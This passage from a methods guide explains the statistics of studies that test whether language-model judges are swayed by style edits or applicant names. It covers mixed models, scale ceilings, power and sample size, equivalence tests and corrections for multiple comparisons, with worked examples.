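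The researchers also divided each kind of judge into random halves. Halves of the same kind correlated at 1.00 and halves of different kinds at 0.996, mostly because the estimate had hit its limit. When they added a random effect for the item each prompt came from, the item effects of the two kinds correlated at 0.74 and the prompt effects at 1.00. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but both kinds of judge clearly tend to flip on the same prompts. Adding a second kind of judge to a study will do little to average out a strange rewrite, which requires more items.

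After a failed fit, dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes, as Chae and colleagues did in their check, is a better first step than dropping the random slopes. Keeping only the random intercepts would bring back the false precision. Another option is to penalise large differences between judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models how swapping the answers or changing the judging criteria affects a panel. It estimates one shared effect for each change and pulls each judge's deviation from that effect towards zero. The same approach can also stabilise the estimates for many edits.

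Their model also includes a multiplier for how strongly each judge responds to differences between items. This would suit judges such as Llama 4 Maverick that mark everything alike. But the model has no random slopes for items. Each change moves a judge's log-odds by the same amount on every item, so the model couldn't describe the reversals that Popov found between documents.

Simpler methods are often enough. If every judge sees both versions of every item, a researcher can average each item's differences across judges and run a t-test on the item averages, as Popov's second study did with briefs. Standard errors clustered by item give much the same result without averaging, because they allow all verdicts on an item to be correlated. The item bootstrap also gives much the same result. All three methods give an interval for the judges in the study. Averaging by judge instead gives an interval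 that generalises to other judges on the same items.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many clusters. With four documents or five judges, they tend to be too small, so the researcher should rely on a t-test with few degrees of freedom or avoid generalising. A full mixed model is most useful when the study aims to generalise to new items and new judges at once, or when not every judge saw every item.

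### Effects on one item and average effects

A logistic mixed model estimates how an edit changes the odds of a particular verdict for a given item and judge. The change in that verdict's overall share can look much smaller, even when both figures are correct.

In the study of 500 items, 40 verdicts moved towards the edited answer and 20 moved away from it. If the edit multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item, the best estimate of that factor from the changed verdicts is 40/20, or 2. The share of verdicts for that answer rose only from 50% to 54%, which multiplies the overall odds by 1.17.

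The odds ratio and the net shift differ because most items are not close calls. Doubling the odds of the targeted answer raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 98% only to 99%. A study with many one-sided items can therefore report a large odds ratio and a small net shift. To get the net shift from a fitted model, a researcher has to predict the probability of the targeted answer for every item in both versions and average the differences.

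*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses an odds ratio to describe how much less likely a decision model's verdict is to flip when the model is more confident. Each additional 0.1 of probability in the original verdict multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47 (interval 0.45 to 0.48). If a verdict given with a probability of 0.6 has a 30% chance of flipping, a comparable verdict has a 17% chance at 0.7, 9% at 0.8 and 4% at 0.9.

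That model has a random intercept for items and a separate baseline for each decision model, but it assumes that confidence has the same effect on every decision model. The narrow interval therefore describes the eight decision models together, and the protection could be noticeably weaker or stronger for a ninth.

### Ceilings and floors

Bounded scores can make an edit seem to affect some items more than others when it doesn't. Suppose an edit raises a judge's underlying opinion of every answer by one point, on a scale that ends at 10. A weak answer goes from 6 to 7. A strong one would go from 9.5 to 10.5, but the judge can only give it a 10, so its score rises by half a point. A difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the edit's effect in one group from its effect in another, would make the edit look half as effective on strong answers. In a mixed model, the same pattern would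 appear as a random slope for items.

Rounding has a similar effect. If a judge gives whole marks, an edit worth 0.3 points that lifts an answer from 6.4 to 6.7 changes its mark from 6 to 7, but an answer that goes from 6.6 to 6.9 stays at 7. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) simulated scores with additive underlying effects and then rounded them to a bounded scale. In 19 of 20 settings, a test for interactions gave significant results more often than the expected 5%. The scale produces these interactions, but they do exist in the rounded scores, so a larger study would only make them more significant.

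Judges can also differ in how they use the ends of a scale. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage emotional attachment, two judges scored the same replies. The first judge's scores for ordinary control conversations averaged 0.29. The second judge rarely gave a zero, and its scores for the same conversations averaged 1.21. Each effect was the score in a test conversation minus the score in its control, so the second judge's high control scores shrank the effects or reversed them. Effects were negative in 8 of 24 comparisons with the second judge and 1 of 24 with the first. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically.

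The simplest precaution is to choose items that score near the middle. Popov deliberately used texts that were not very good, and all the marks in the first study fell between 2.5 and 6.8. The marks were still coarse, with three values making up 76% of Sonnet's. An average effect of 0.1 points therefore means that Sonnet chose a higher value slightly more often, not that every mark rose by 0.1.

Researchers can also check whether an effect persists away from the limit of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how seeing an earlier score changes a judge's own score. Scores fell more when they started closer to the maximum of 5, which could have been an effect of the scale. But they still fell by 0.23 points (interval 0.10 to 0.34) on tasks that didn't start near the maximum.

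A Tobit model treats a score at the limit of the scale as an underlying opinion at or beyond that limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on people's attitudes to policy risks, compared this model with ordinary regression. In its first study, about 27% of people gave the top rating on one question both with and without the treatment, and the two methods agreed. In the second, the treatment raised the share of top ratings by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger. The correction depends on an assumption about how opinions beyond the limit are distributed, which we can't confirm from the scores.

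Verdicts have a ceiling too, so the edit in the earlier example of position preference added fewer points when the targeted answer came first. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the problems of applying difference-in-differences to such limited outcomes and recommends alternatives, including logit models, which work in log-odds.

Log-odds are only one possible scale, so an interaction is safest to trust when it appears on several. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared a rise in accuracy from 17% to 62% on easy benchmark items with a rise from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was larger by 36 percentage points, by 1.7 in log-odds, and by 33 percentage points in the share of remaining errors removed, and all three intervals excluded zero. An interaction that appears in percentage points but not in log-odds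 may reflect only differences in the items' starting rates.

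## How many items and judges a small effect requires

Before collecting any verdicts, researchers can calculate how large a study has to be. A formula gives the number of items for one judge and paired edits, but a simulation is more reliable when there are several judges that react differently. Both methods require researchers to choose the smallest effect worth detecting, because detecting a shift of 2 points takes about six times as many items as detecting a shift of 5.

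### Items for one judge

Let d be the share of discordant pairs, which is the flip rate, and s the net shift that the study should be able to detect. For McNemar's test, the number of items is

n = [z(α/2) × √d + z(β) × √(d − s²)]² / s²

At 5% significance, z(α/2) is 1.96, and at 80% power, z(β) is 0.84. Each item's verdict changes by +1, 0 or −1. If the edit has no net effect, these changes have a standard deviation of √d, so the observed shift must exceed 1.96 × √d/√n to be significant. If the true shift is s, the observed shift varies around s with a standard deviation of √(d − s²)/√n. Power reaches 80% when s is 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold, and solving for n gives the formula.

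Suppose an edit moves 6% of verdicts towards the edited answer and 4% away from it, so that d = 0.10 and s = 0.02:

n = [1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.84 × 0.3156]² / 0.0004 ≈ 1,960

If the researcher used different items for the two versions and the judge picked the targeted answer about half the time, each group would need about 9,800 items. The unpaired study would need five times as many verdicts.

| Flip rate | Items for a 1-point shift | Items for a 2-point shift | Items for a 5-point shift |
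|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 155 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,880 | 940 |

For small shifts, a good approximation of the number of items is n = 7.85 × d/s², where d is the flip rate and s is the shift. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of items, and doubling the flip rate doubles it. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several formulas, which differ mainly in the variance they assume when the effect is real. The choice hardly matters for shifts this small, since the approximation gives 1,962 items instead of 1,960.

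The choice of test can affect how many pairs are needed. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p test needs at most three more pairs than the plain McNemar test for the same power, while the exact test has considerably less power than either.

Researchers who know the two shares of verdicts but not the flip rate can use the correlation between the paired verdicts instead. The statistics package Stata has a planning command, *power pairedproportions*, that accepts either. In one of its examples, where the share falls from 53% to 43% over 100 pairs, power is 35% if the correlation is 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8.

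The flip rate usually has to come from a pilot, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 5 out of 50 verdicts change, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Detecting a 2-point shift could then require anywhere from about 650 to 4,300 items. It is safer to plan for a flip rate near the top of that interval, or to recalculate the number of items using the flip rate observed in the main study, without looking at the direction of the changes.

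Researchers can set the net shift in the formula to the smallest effect of interest. They should not take it from the pilot, because the pilot's estimate of the shift is even noisier. The study may still miss a smaller real effect, but the researchers have already judged such an effect unimportant.

Few studies of machine judges report a power calculation. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) report one in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which tests whether models favour their own medical answers. They wanted 90% power to detect a judge that prefers its own model's answer 65% of the time instead of 50%. This requires about 114 observations, and they had 620 questions and 200 simulated consultations, which was ample for the large bias they found. Detecting a preference of 52% with the same power would require about 6,600 observations, so a sample large enough for one kind of bias can be far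 too small for another.

### What chance flips cost

Chance flips raise the flip rate d, and so raise the number of items the study needs. Suppose an edit reverses the verdict on 4% of items, 3% towards the edited answer and 1% away from it, for a net shift of 2 percentage points. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, the flip rate is 4% and the study needs about 780 items.

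If chance flips are equally common before and after the edit, their rate adds to the 4%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found chance-flip rates on preference data of 1.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. At those rates, a study of the same edit would need about 1,140 items with Sol and 2,610 with Haiku, even if the edit affects both judges in the same way.

### More items or more runs

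Whether it is worth averaging several runs to reduce this noise depends on the cost of an item. Suppose a team has $1,000 and pays 2 cents per request. Its judge is the one from the 500-item study, with a variance of 0.038 in the edit's true effect between items and a chance flip rate of 8%. With R runs per version,

variance of the net shift = (0.038 + 0.08/R) / n

The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The table compares items that cost $2 each to prepare, because people check every rewrite, with items that cost 2 cents each, because a program does all the preparation.

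| Runs per version | Items at $2 | Minimum detectable effect | Items at 2 cents | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 4.3 points | 16,666 | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 471 | 3.3 points | 7,142 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 416 | 2.9 points | 2,380 | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 312 | 3.2 points | 819 | 2.0 points |

With expensive items, ten runs are best. They cost the team 74 items but cut the minimum detectable effect by a third. With cheap items, every extra run makes the study worse. The best number of runs is

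R = √[(2 × run variance / effect variance) × (cost of preparing an item / cost of running both versions once)]

which gives about 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. The cheap items look like a bargain, but only if the unchecked rewrites leave the content alone. Otherwise the team will measure the wrong effect very precisely.

### Simulating a study with several judges

The formula for McNemar's test assumes that verdicts on different items are independent and that one judge gives them all. With several judges, the variance formula for mixed-effects models gives a first estimate of power, but it ignores the uncertainty in the variances themselves, which is serious with few judges. A simulation includes it:

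1. Run a pilot with several judges, both versions of each item and at least two runs per version. Estimate how much the baseline verdicts and the effect of the edit vary between items, between judges and between combinations of the two.
2. Choose a design, such as 300 items and 8 judges, and the average effect that the study should detect.
3. Draw a random baseline and a random reaction to the edit for every simulated item and judge. Turn them into a probability for each verdict and draw the verdict at random with that probability.
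4. Fit exactly the model planned for the real data, including its random slopes, and record whether it detects an effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of simulated studies that detect the effect is the power.
6. Set the average effect to zero and repeat the simulation. If the model now detects an effect in much more than 5% of studies, it gives too many false positives and needs changing before the power figure means anything.

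With 1,000 simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can then adjust the numbers of items, judges and runs until they find a design with enough power that fits their budget. They can also turn some simulated verdicts into ties or refusals, at the rates seen in the pilot.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variance between judges, so it makes sense to repeat the whole simulation with a larger variance. A design that has 80% power at the estimated variance but only 40% at twice that variance is risky.

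### Why power levels off

A study meant to describe judges and items in general needs enough of both. Adding only items or only judges raises power towards a maximum below 100%, and that maximum can be quite low.

The next table assumes an average effect of 4 points. It uses the variances from the section on mixed-effects models, where the effect of the edit has a standard deviation of 5 points between judges and about 14 between items. Each figure is the power of a t-test on the averages for each judge or each item.

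| Judges, with unlimited items | Highest possible power | Items, with unlimited judges | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 25 | 27% |
| 10 | 62% | 50 | 50% |
| 15 | 82% | 100 | 80% |
| 20 | 92% | 200 | 98% |

So a study with five judges would miss this effect almost three times out of four, however many items it had. The limit doesn't apply to a fixed panel.

Studies with human judges more often have too few items. The detective-story study had 369 participants but only four stories. If the standard deviation of rhetoric's effect between stories were 5 points, an estimate for such stories in general would have a margin of error of at least ±8 points, even with a million participants.

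Psychologists have the same problem when participants respond to a set of faces or words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out that researchers usually want to generalise to other participants and other faces. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* concludes that repeat studies should use new stimuli, and often more of them. A team that repeats a style experiment with the original 40 answers and ten times as many judges may only confirm an effect peculiar to those answers.

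### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

A small study usually misses a small effect. When it finds one, the estimate is likely too large, because only an overestimate can reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

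The table applies their calculation to the edit with a flip rate of 10% and a true net shift of 2 points. It uses a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest study because only about ten verdicts change.

| Items | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 5% |
| 250 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 500 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 1.4 | almost none |
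| 1,960 | 80% | 1.1 | almost none |

If many teams each tested this edit on 100 items and published only significant results, the average published shift would be between 7 and 8 points, and one published result in twenty would show the edit hurting the answer when it actually helps. A later team that planned its study around the published average would use far too few items and probably detect no effect.

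In the detective-story study, the estimate for length had a standard error of about 5.9 points, so only an estimated shift of at least 11.5 points could be significant. If the true effect of length was 8.6 points, the same as the pooled effect, a significant result would have overstated it by at least a third, and by about 80% on average. The actual estimate of 11.1 points fell just short of significance.

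A large sample can still be too small to estimate a tiny effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%, with a p-value of .015. Other research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well below 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate the difference eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

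The calculation depends on a plausible value for the true effect, which must come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying several values based on the earlier literature. For a new kind of style edit there may be no literature, and published effects of similar edits may be exaggerated. Using a range of values, such as 1, 2 and 5 points, then reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess.

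### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers calculate power after the study by putting the observed effect into the formula. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. The 500-item study had a p-value of .0098, and putting its flip rate and net shift into the power formula gives 73%. Any study with the same p-value would get about 73%, and any study with a p-value of .05 would get about 50%.

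A nonsignificant result therefore almost always comes with low observed power, so researchers who blame the low power for the result are only restating the p-value. Hoenig and Heisey also point out a paradox. If two studies find nothing significant, the one with higher observed power seems to give better evidence that there is no effect, but it also has the lower p-value, which is stronger evidence against that conclusion.

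*JudgeSense*, the benchmark of reworded instructions, comes close to this mistake. The effect it measures is how much more agreement falls when a request is reworded than when it is repeated. For each judge on each task, it calculates a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors and calls the result underpowered if the observed effect is smaller.

| Task | Judges with interpretable results | Average loss of agreement | Underpowered results |
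|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 19 | 18.1 points | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | 5.7 points | 10 |
| Preference between answers | 20 | 4.5 points | 13 |
| Relevance of passages | 24 | 3.4 points | 13 |

On three of the four tasks, roughly half of the results were underpowered, meaning that the test could not have reliably detected an effect of the size reported. This is a good reason not to read much into the results for individual judges. However, a result is labelled underpowered when its estimate is below 2.8 standard errors, which is equivalent to a p-value above about .005, so the label is another form of observed power. On relevance, for example, Kimi K3 lost 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.0. Its minimum detectable effect was about 2 points, so the result counts as underpowered although the interval excludes zero. Across all tasks, 68 of the 87 results were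 significant after a correction for multiple tests and 36 were underpowered, so at least 17 were both.

The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning the next study. For Claude Haiku on relevance, it was about 3.9 points with 250 items. Detecting an effect of 2 points, the threshold *JudgeSense* sets for an important effect, would take about 930 items. The added items should cover new search topics, because the existing 250 come from only 50.

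*JudgeSense* instead bases its main conclusions on averages over judges, but its 25 models amount to fewer independent judges because they come from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven models. Treating the developers as the independent units made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. The average loss was then clearly above 2 points for coherence and factual accuracy, but not for preference or relevance. All four tasks would have cleared that threshold if the models had been treated as independent.

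The comparison with 2 points is more informative than the usual comparison with zero. With two possible verdicts, the expected loss is the average of (p₁ − p₀)², as is the excess flip rate when researchers repeat both versions. This average is zero only if the change of wording alters none of the probabilities, which is hard to believe, so a large enough study would always find a significant effect.

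*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses another method to find a sample size from the results. The study compared models' essay marks with human marks, starting with five essays and adding five at a time until the 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference excluded zero. The smallest sample that revealed a bias ranged from 5 essays to 1,460, and in two cases even the full dataset was not enough.

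These numbers show how much the requirement depends on the size of the bias, but they are too low for planning. If a model had no bias and was equally likely to mark an essay too high or too low, all five differences would have the same sign one time in 16, and the procedure would stop and report a bias. Each further batch of five would add another chance of a false report. Even without this problem, a new study with just enough essays for the interval to exclude zero would have only about 50% power, and it would need roughly twice as many for 80%.

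### Showing that a shift is too small to matter

A nonsignificant result can mean that the edit has no important effect or that the study was too small to find one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Researchers need an equivalence test to support the claim that an effect is unimportant.

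An equivalence test starts by assuming that the shift is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, Δ, in one direction or the other. The data must then rule this out. The usual method, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the shift is below Δ and the other for whether it is above −Δ. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

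Suppose that in a study of 500 items, 32 verdicts moved towards the edited answer and 28 moved away from it. The net shift is 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to 3.3 points, and McNemar's test gives p = .61. If Δ, the smallest shift that matters, is 5 points, the study shows that the net shift is too small to matter. If Δ is 2 points, the result is inconclusive. These conclusions apply only to the net shift, not to the flip rate, which is 12%.

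Showing equivalence also takes many items. With a flip rate of 10% and a true shift of zero, a study needs about 2,140 items for 80% power to show that the shift is within ±2 points, and about 340 to show that it is within ±5 points. If the true shift is 1 point, the ±2-point test needs about 6,200 items, because the true shift is then only 1 point from the limit.

The outcome depends on Δ, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. They can base it on how the verdicts will be used, for instance on the largest advantage that a debate's designers would let a debater gain through tone. They can also base it on an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a repeat of an experiment on electrical brain stimulation, uses the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the earlier study had 500 items and a flip rate of 12%, that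 effect would be a shift of about 2.4 points. Ruling out anything larger would show that the earlier study was too small to detect the effect reliably, though a smaller effect could still exist.

High power is not a substitute for this test, because a study with 97% power to detect a 4-point shift can find nothing significant and still not rule that shift out. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an estimate of 2 and a standard error just above 1. The result isn't significant and the power to detect an effect of 4 is 97%, but the 95% interval reaches 4.01, so the data are compatible with an effect of 4.

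### An audit with 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran combined several of these methods in their study of applicants' names. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

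The study used 12 applications in each field and combined each with 40 pairs of names. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. With the extensions described below, the total was 40,726 requests. The planned analysis had 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The primary test was whether the effect of Black names in hiring differs between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

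That interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the published one in the opposite direction, so the lack of significance proves little. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore ran equivalence tests, with margins set beforehand at the published effects of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

| Result for Black applicants in hiring | Estimate | 95% interval | Largest effect not ruled out by the equivalence test | Margin |
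|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking, in positions | +0.008 | −0.044 to 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The rating effect differs from zero before correction and is smaller than the published effect. Both can be true because an interval can exclude both zero and the margin. The most likely explanation is a small advantage of about half the published size.

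For the ranking result, the original 150 groups of applications gave an interval of about ±0.11 positions, too wide for a margin of 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 groups, which narrowed the interval to ±0.05. They report that they decided to add these groups after seeing the first estimate. The margin was already fixed, but the result still deserves a little less weight than one from a sample size chosen in advance.

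The study did not extend the rankings in lending and triage, where the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. Even if the estimate had been zero, its 90% interval would have been wider than the margin, so the study could not have shown equivalence in either domain. Detecting an effect of 0.067 positions with 80% power would take about four times as many groups in lending and twelve times as many in triage. The added groups would reuse the same 12 applications, so they would provide little evidence about other applications.

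Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the original charity materials through their own procedure. The estimates were in the same direction as the published ones, but both intervals included zero. The result is compatible with a real effect that depends on those materials and with no effect.

The audit's format also affected the rankings. When four applications differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood), the models ranked them equal every time, so these groups gave no estimate of bias. In groups that mixed applications of different quality, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), which is at least comparable to any effect of the names.

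Studies of style can use the same procedure but not the same numbers. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names, so their findings aren't evidence that judges ignore a confident or angry tone. A style edit is also harder to test for equivalence, because it can change the content. If a confident rewrite gains 4 points through its tone and loses 4 because it is less clear, the net shift is zero, and researchers running a large study would conclude that the edit is harmless.

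### Planted effects

An equivalence test assumes that the analysis would have found an effect if one existed. A mistake in matching verdicts to items, for example, could hide a real shift and still produce a narrow interval around zero. Researchers can check for such mistakes by adding an effect of known size to the data and seeing whether the whole analysis detects it.

Vohra and Ravikiran's analysis reliably recovered planted disparities of 0.25 and above, but not those of 0.10 and 0.05, which are closer to the effects in dispute. They therefore consider the equivalence tests their strongest evidence.

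To plant a shift of 2 points in a style study with 500 items, researchers randomly pick ten items on which the judge chose the other answer after the edit, and record the targeted answer instead. The estimated net shift should rise by exactly 2 points. Whether the shift is then statistically significant depends partly on luck, so one planted dataset per effect size isn't enough to measure power. Researchers can instead draw many new samples of items from their data, remove the observed average shift, and plant the same effect in each sample. The share of samples in which they detect the effect estimates the power without any assumptions about how verdicts vary between items.

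Such a test covers only the steps after the judge has answered. It can't reveal that the edit was too weak for any judge to notice, or that the prompt accidentally contained the original text twice. Checking the earlier steps requires an edit known to change verdicts.

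## Testing many kinds of edit at once

Researchers rarely test only one style edit. Suppose they test 12, such as a confident tone or bullet points, and none has any effect on the judge. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one is 46%. Statisticians call such a set of tests a family, and the chance of at least one false positive in it is the family-wise error rate.

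### Which tests belong to one family

Measuring two outcomes (the net shift and the flip rate) for twelve edits, five judges and three datasets requires 360 tests. If no edit had any effect, about 18 of them would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

A sensible rule is to put all the tests that could support the same claim into one family. If a paper claims that style sways a particular judge, the family is the 12 tests on that judge, one for each edit. If it claims that style sways language-model judges, a positive result for any of the five judges would support the claim, so the family has 60 tests. Naming one main outcome in advance keeps the second outcome from doubling the size of the family.

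Researchers should choose the family, the set of tests they will correct together, before they see any verdicts, because the choice can determine whether a result is significant. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose the test of a confident tone gives p = .012. In a family of four edits the threshold is .0125 and the result is significant, but in a family of five the threshold is .01 and it isn't. A researcher who had tested five edits could make the result significant by leaving one of the others out of the paper.

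### Twelve p-values and four corrections

Suppose the 12 tests give p-values of .001, .004, .0048, .012, .019, .03, .045, .12, .2, .35, .6 and .8. Without correction, seven are significant. The table shows the limits that four corrections set for those seven.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | .0042 | .0042 | .0042 | .0013 |
| .004 | .0042 | .0045 | .0083 | .0027 |
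| .0048 | .0042 | .0050 | .0125 | .0040 |
| .012 | .0042 | .0056 | .0167 | .0054 |
| .019 | .0042 | .0063 | .0208 | .0067 |
| .03 | .0042 | .0071 | .0250 | .0081 |
| .045 | .0042 | .0083 | .0292 | .0094 |
| Significant edits | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with .05/12, the next with .05/11, then .05/10, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, here .012. Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Holm always finds at least as many effects as Bonferroni, so it is better for deciding which edits are significant.

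The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying .05/12 by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. The largest p-value at or below its limit is declared significant, along with all smaller ones. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) explains that if the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is 5% times the share of edits that have no effect. If six of the 12 edits had no effect, the rate would be 2.5%. This is an average over many studies, so it doesn't tell us how many of these five results are false.

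Controlling the false discovery rate suits a screening study whose findings will be tested again. Holm's method is safer if a single false positive would do harm, for instance by leading a developer to ban a harmless style from debates.

Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the choice of family can also make a style edit significant when nothing about that edit has changed. Suppose the researchers add 12 content edits that are certain to change the verdict, to check that the judge reads the answers. The tiny p-values of these edits push the style edits to higher ranks, and the style edit with p = .03 becomes significant. Researchers should therefore leave such checks out of the family.

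*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* applies the method separately to its tests of decision models, its tests of language models, and its comparisons between judges or request formats. It does not correct its other rule, under which a judge counts as biased if the whole interval for the excess flip rate lies above 5 points. This probably did little harm. A judge with a true excess of exactly 5 points would meet the rule about 2.5% of the time, so if all eight decision models had that excess in each of the eleven tests in which the verdict should stay the same, about two of the 88 results would meet it, whereas 43 did.

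### Tests that share the original verdicts

Most studies compare every edit with the same original verdicts, so the tests are not independent. If the judge happens to reject the targeted answer unusually often in the original run, all 12 edits will seem to help that answer.

The estimated shift for each kind of edit is the verdict on the edited version minus the verdict on the original, averaged over items. If v is the variance of a verdict between readings of the same item, each item's difference has variance 2v when the edit has no effect. The differences for two kinds of edit have covariance v if they share the same original verdict, so their correlation is ½. With 12 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is then about 32%, compared with 46% if the tests were independent, so Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary.

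Running the original several times reduces the correlation to 1/(R + 1), where R is the number of runs. Five runs would lower it to 1/6 and cut the run-to-run variance of each of the 12 comparisons by 40%, with only four extra requests per item.

Another solution is a permutation test that measures the correlation from the data. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), the method known as maxT is by far the most popular way to control the family-wise error rate by resampling. For a study with 12 edits, it could work as follows:

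1. Calculate McNemar's statistic for each edit.
2. Within each item, shuffle the 13 labels (the original and the 12 edits) among the 13 verdicts.
3. Recalculate all 12 statistics from the shuffled data and keep only the largest.
4. Do this 9,999 times and find the smallest cut-off that at most 499 of these largest statistics reach.
5. Declare every edit significant whose real statistic reaches the cut-off.

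The number 499 comes from a formula in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016), which counts the real data as one more shuffle, so that (499 + 1)/10,000 is 5%. Each shuffle supplies all 12 statistics, which preserves the correlation between them. With a correlation of ½, the cut-off corresponds to a p-value of about .0056 instead of Bonferroni's .0042, and three of the edits in the example pass. A step-down version removes the edits that have passed and calculates a new cut-off for the rest, as Holm's method does.

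The shuffling treats all 13 versions as interchangeable, so the guarantee is exact only if none of the edits has an effect. If some do, their verdicts get mixed in with the rest. In one set of simulations with correlated tests, *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) reports family-wise error rates between 4% and 7% for this type of method, and attributes the excess over 5% to the limited number of simulations.

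The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also holds under positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely. Tests with shared originals usually behave like this, though this is hard to verify. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction covers any kind of dependence by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) describes this correction as often too conservative. In the example, the correction finds only one edit, while Bonferroni finds two and gives a stronger guarantee under the same conditions.

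The same paper warns that strong dependence can make the Benjamini-Hochberg method's results highly variable. In a style study, an unusual run of the originals could produce several false positives at once, even if the average over many studies stayed below 5%.

### What a correction costs

Detecting a net shift of 2 points with 80% power takes 1,960 items when the flip rate is 10%. Applying a Bonferroni correction for 12 edits raises z(α/2) from 1.96 to 2.87 and the number of items needed to about 3,430. With only 1,960 items, the power for each edit would fall to 47%.

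The number of items required grows slowly after that. A study of 100 edits would need about 4,670 items, but it would have to run every edit on all of them. Dropping a few unpromising edits therefore saves more requests by not running those edits than by loosening the correction for multiple comparisons, which only slightly reduces the number of items needed.

### Cochran's Q and 60 judge designs

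Researchers can also ask whether any of the versions differ before asking which ones do. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two versions. Let k be the number of versions, Gⱼ the number of verdicts for the targeted answer under version j, and Lᵢ the number of versions under which the judge picks that answer on item i. Then

Q = (k − 1) × [k × ΣGⱼ² − (ΣGⱼ)²] / [k × ΣLᵢ − ΣLᵢ²]

If the choice of version doesn't affect the verdict, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With only two versions, Q equals McNemar's statistic, so it is again 6.67 for the 500-item study.

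Even when Q is significant, tests of the individual edits still need correction for multiple comparisons. If one of the 12 edits has a large effect, Q will almost certainly be significant, but if the other 11 have no effect, independent tests of them at the 5% level still have a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive.

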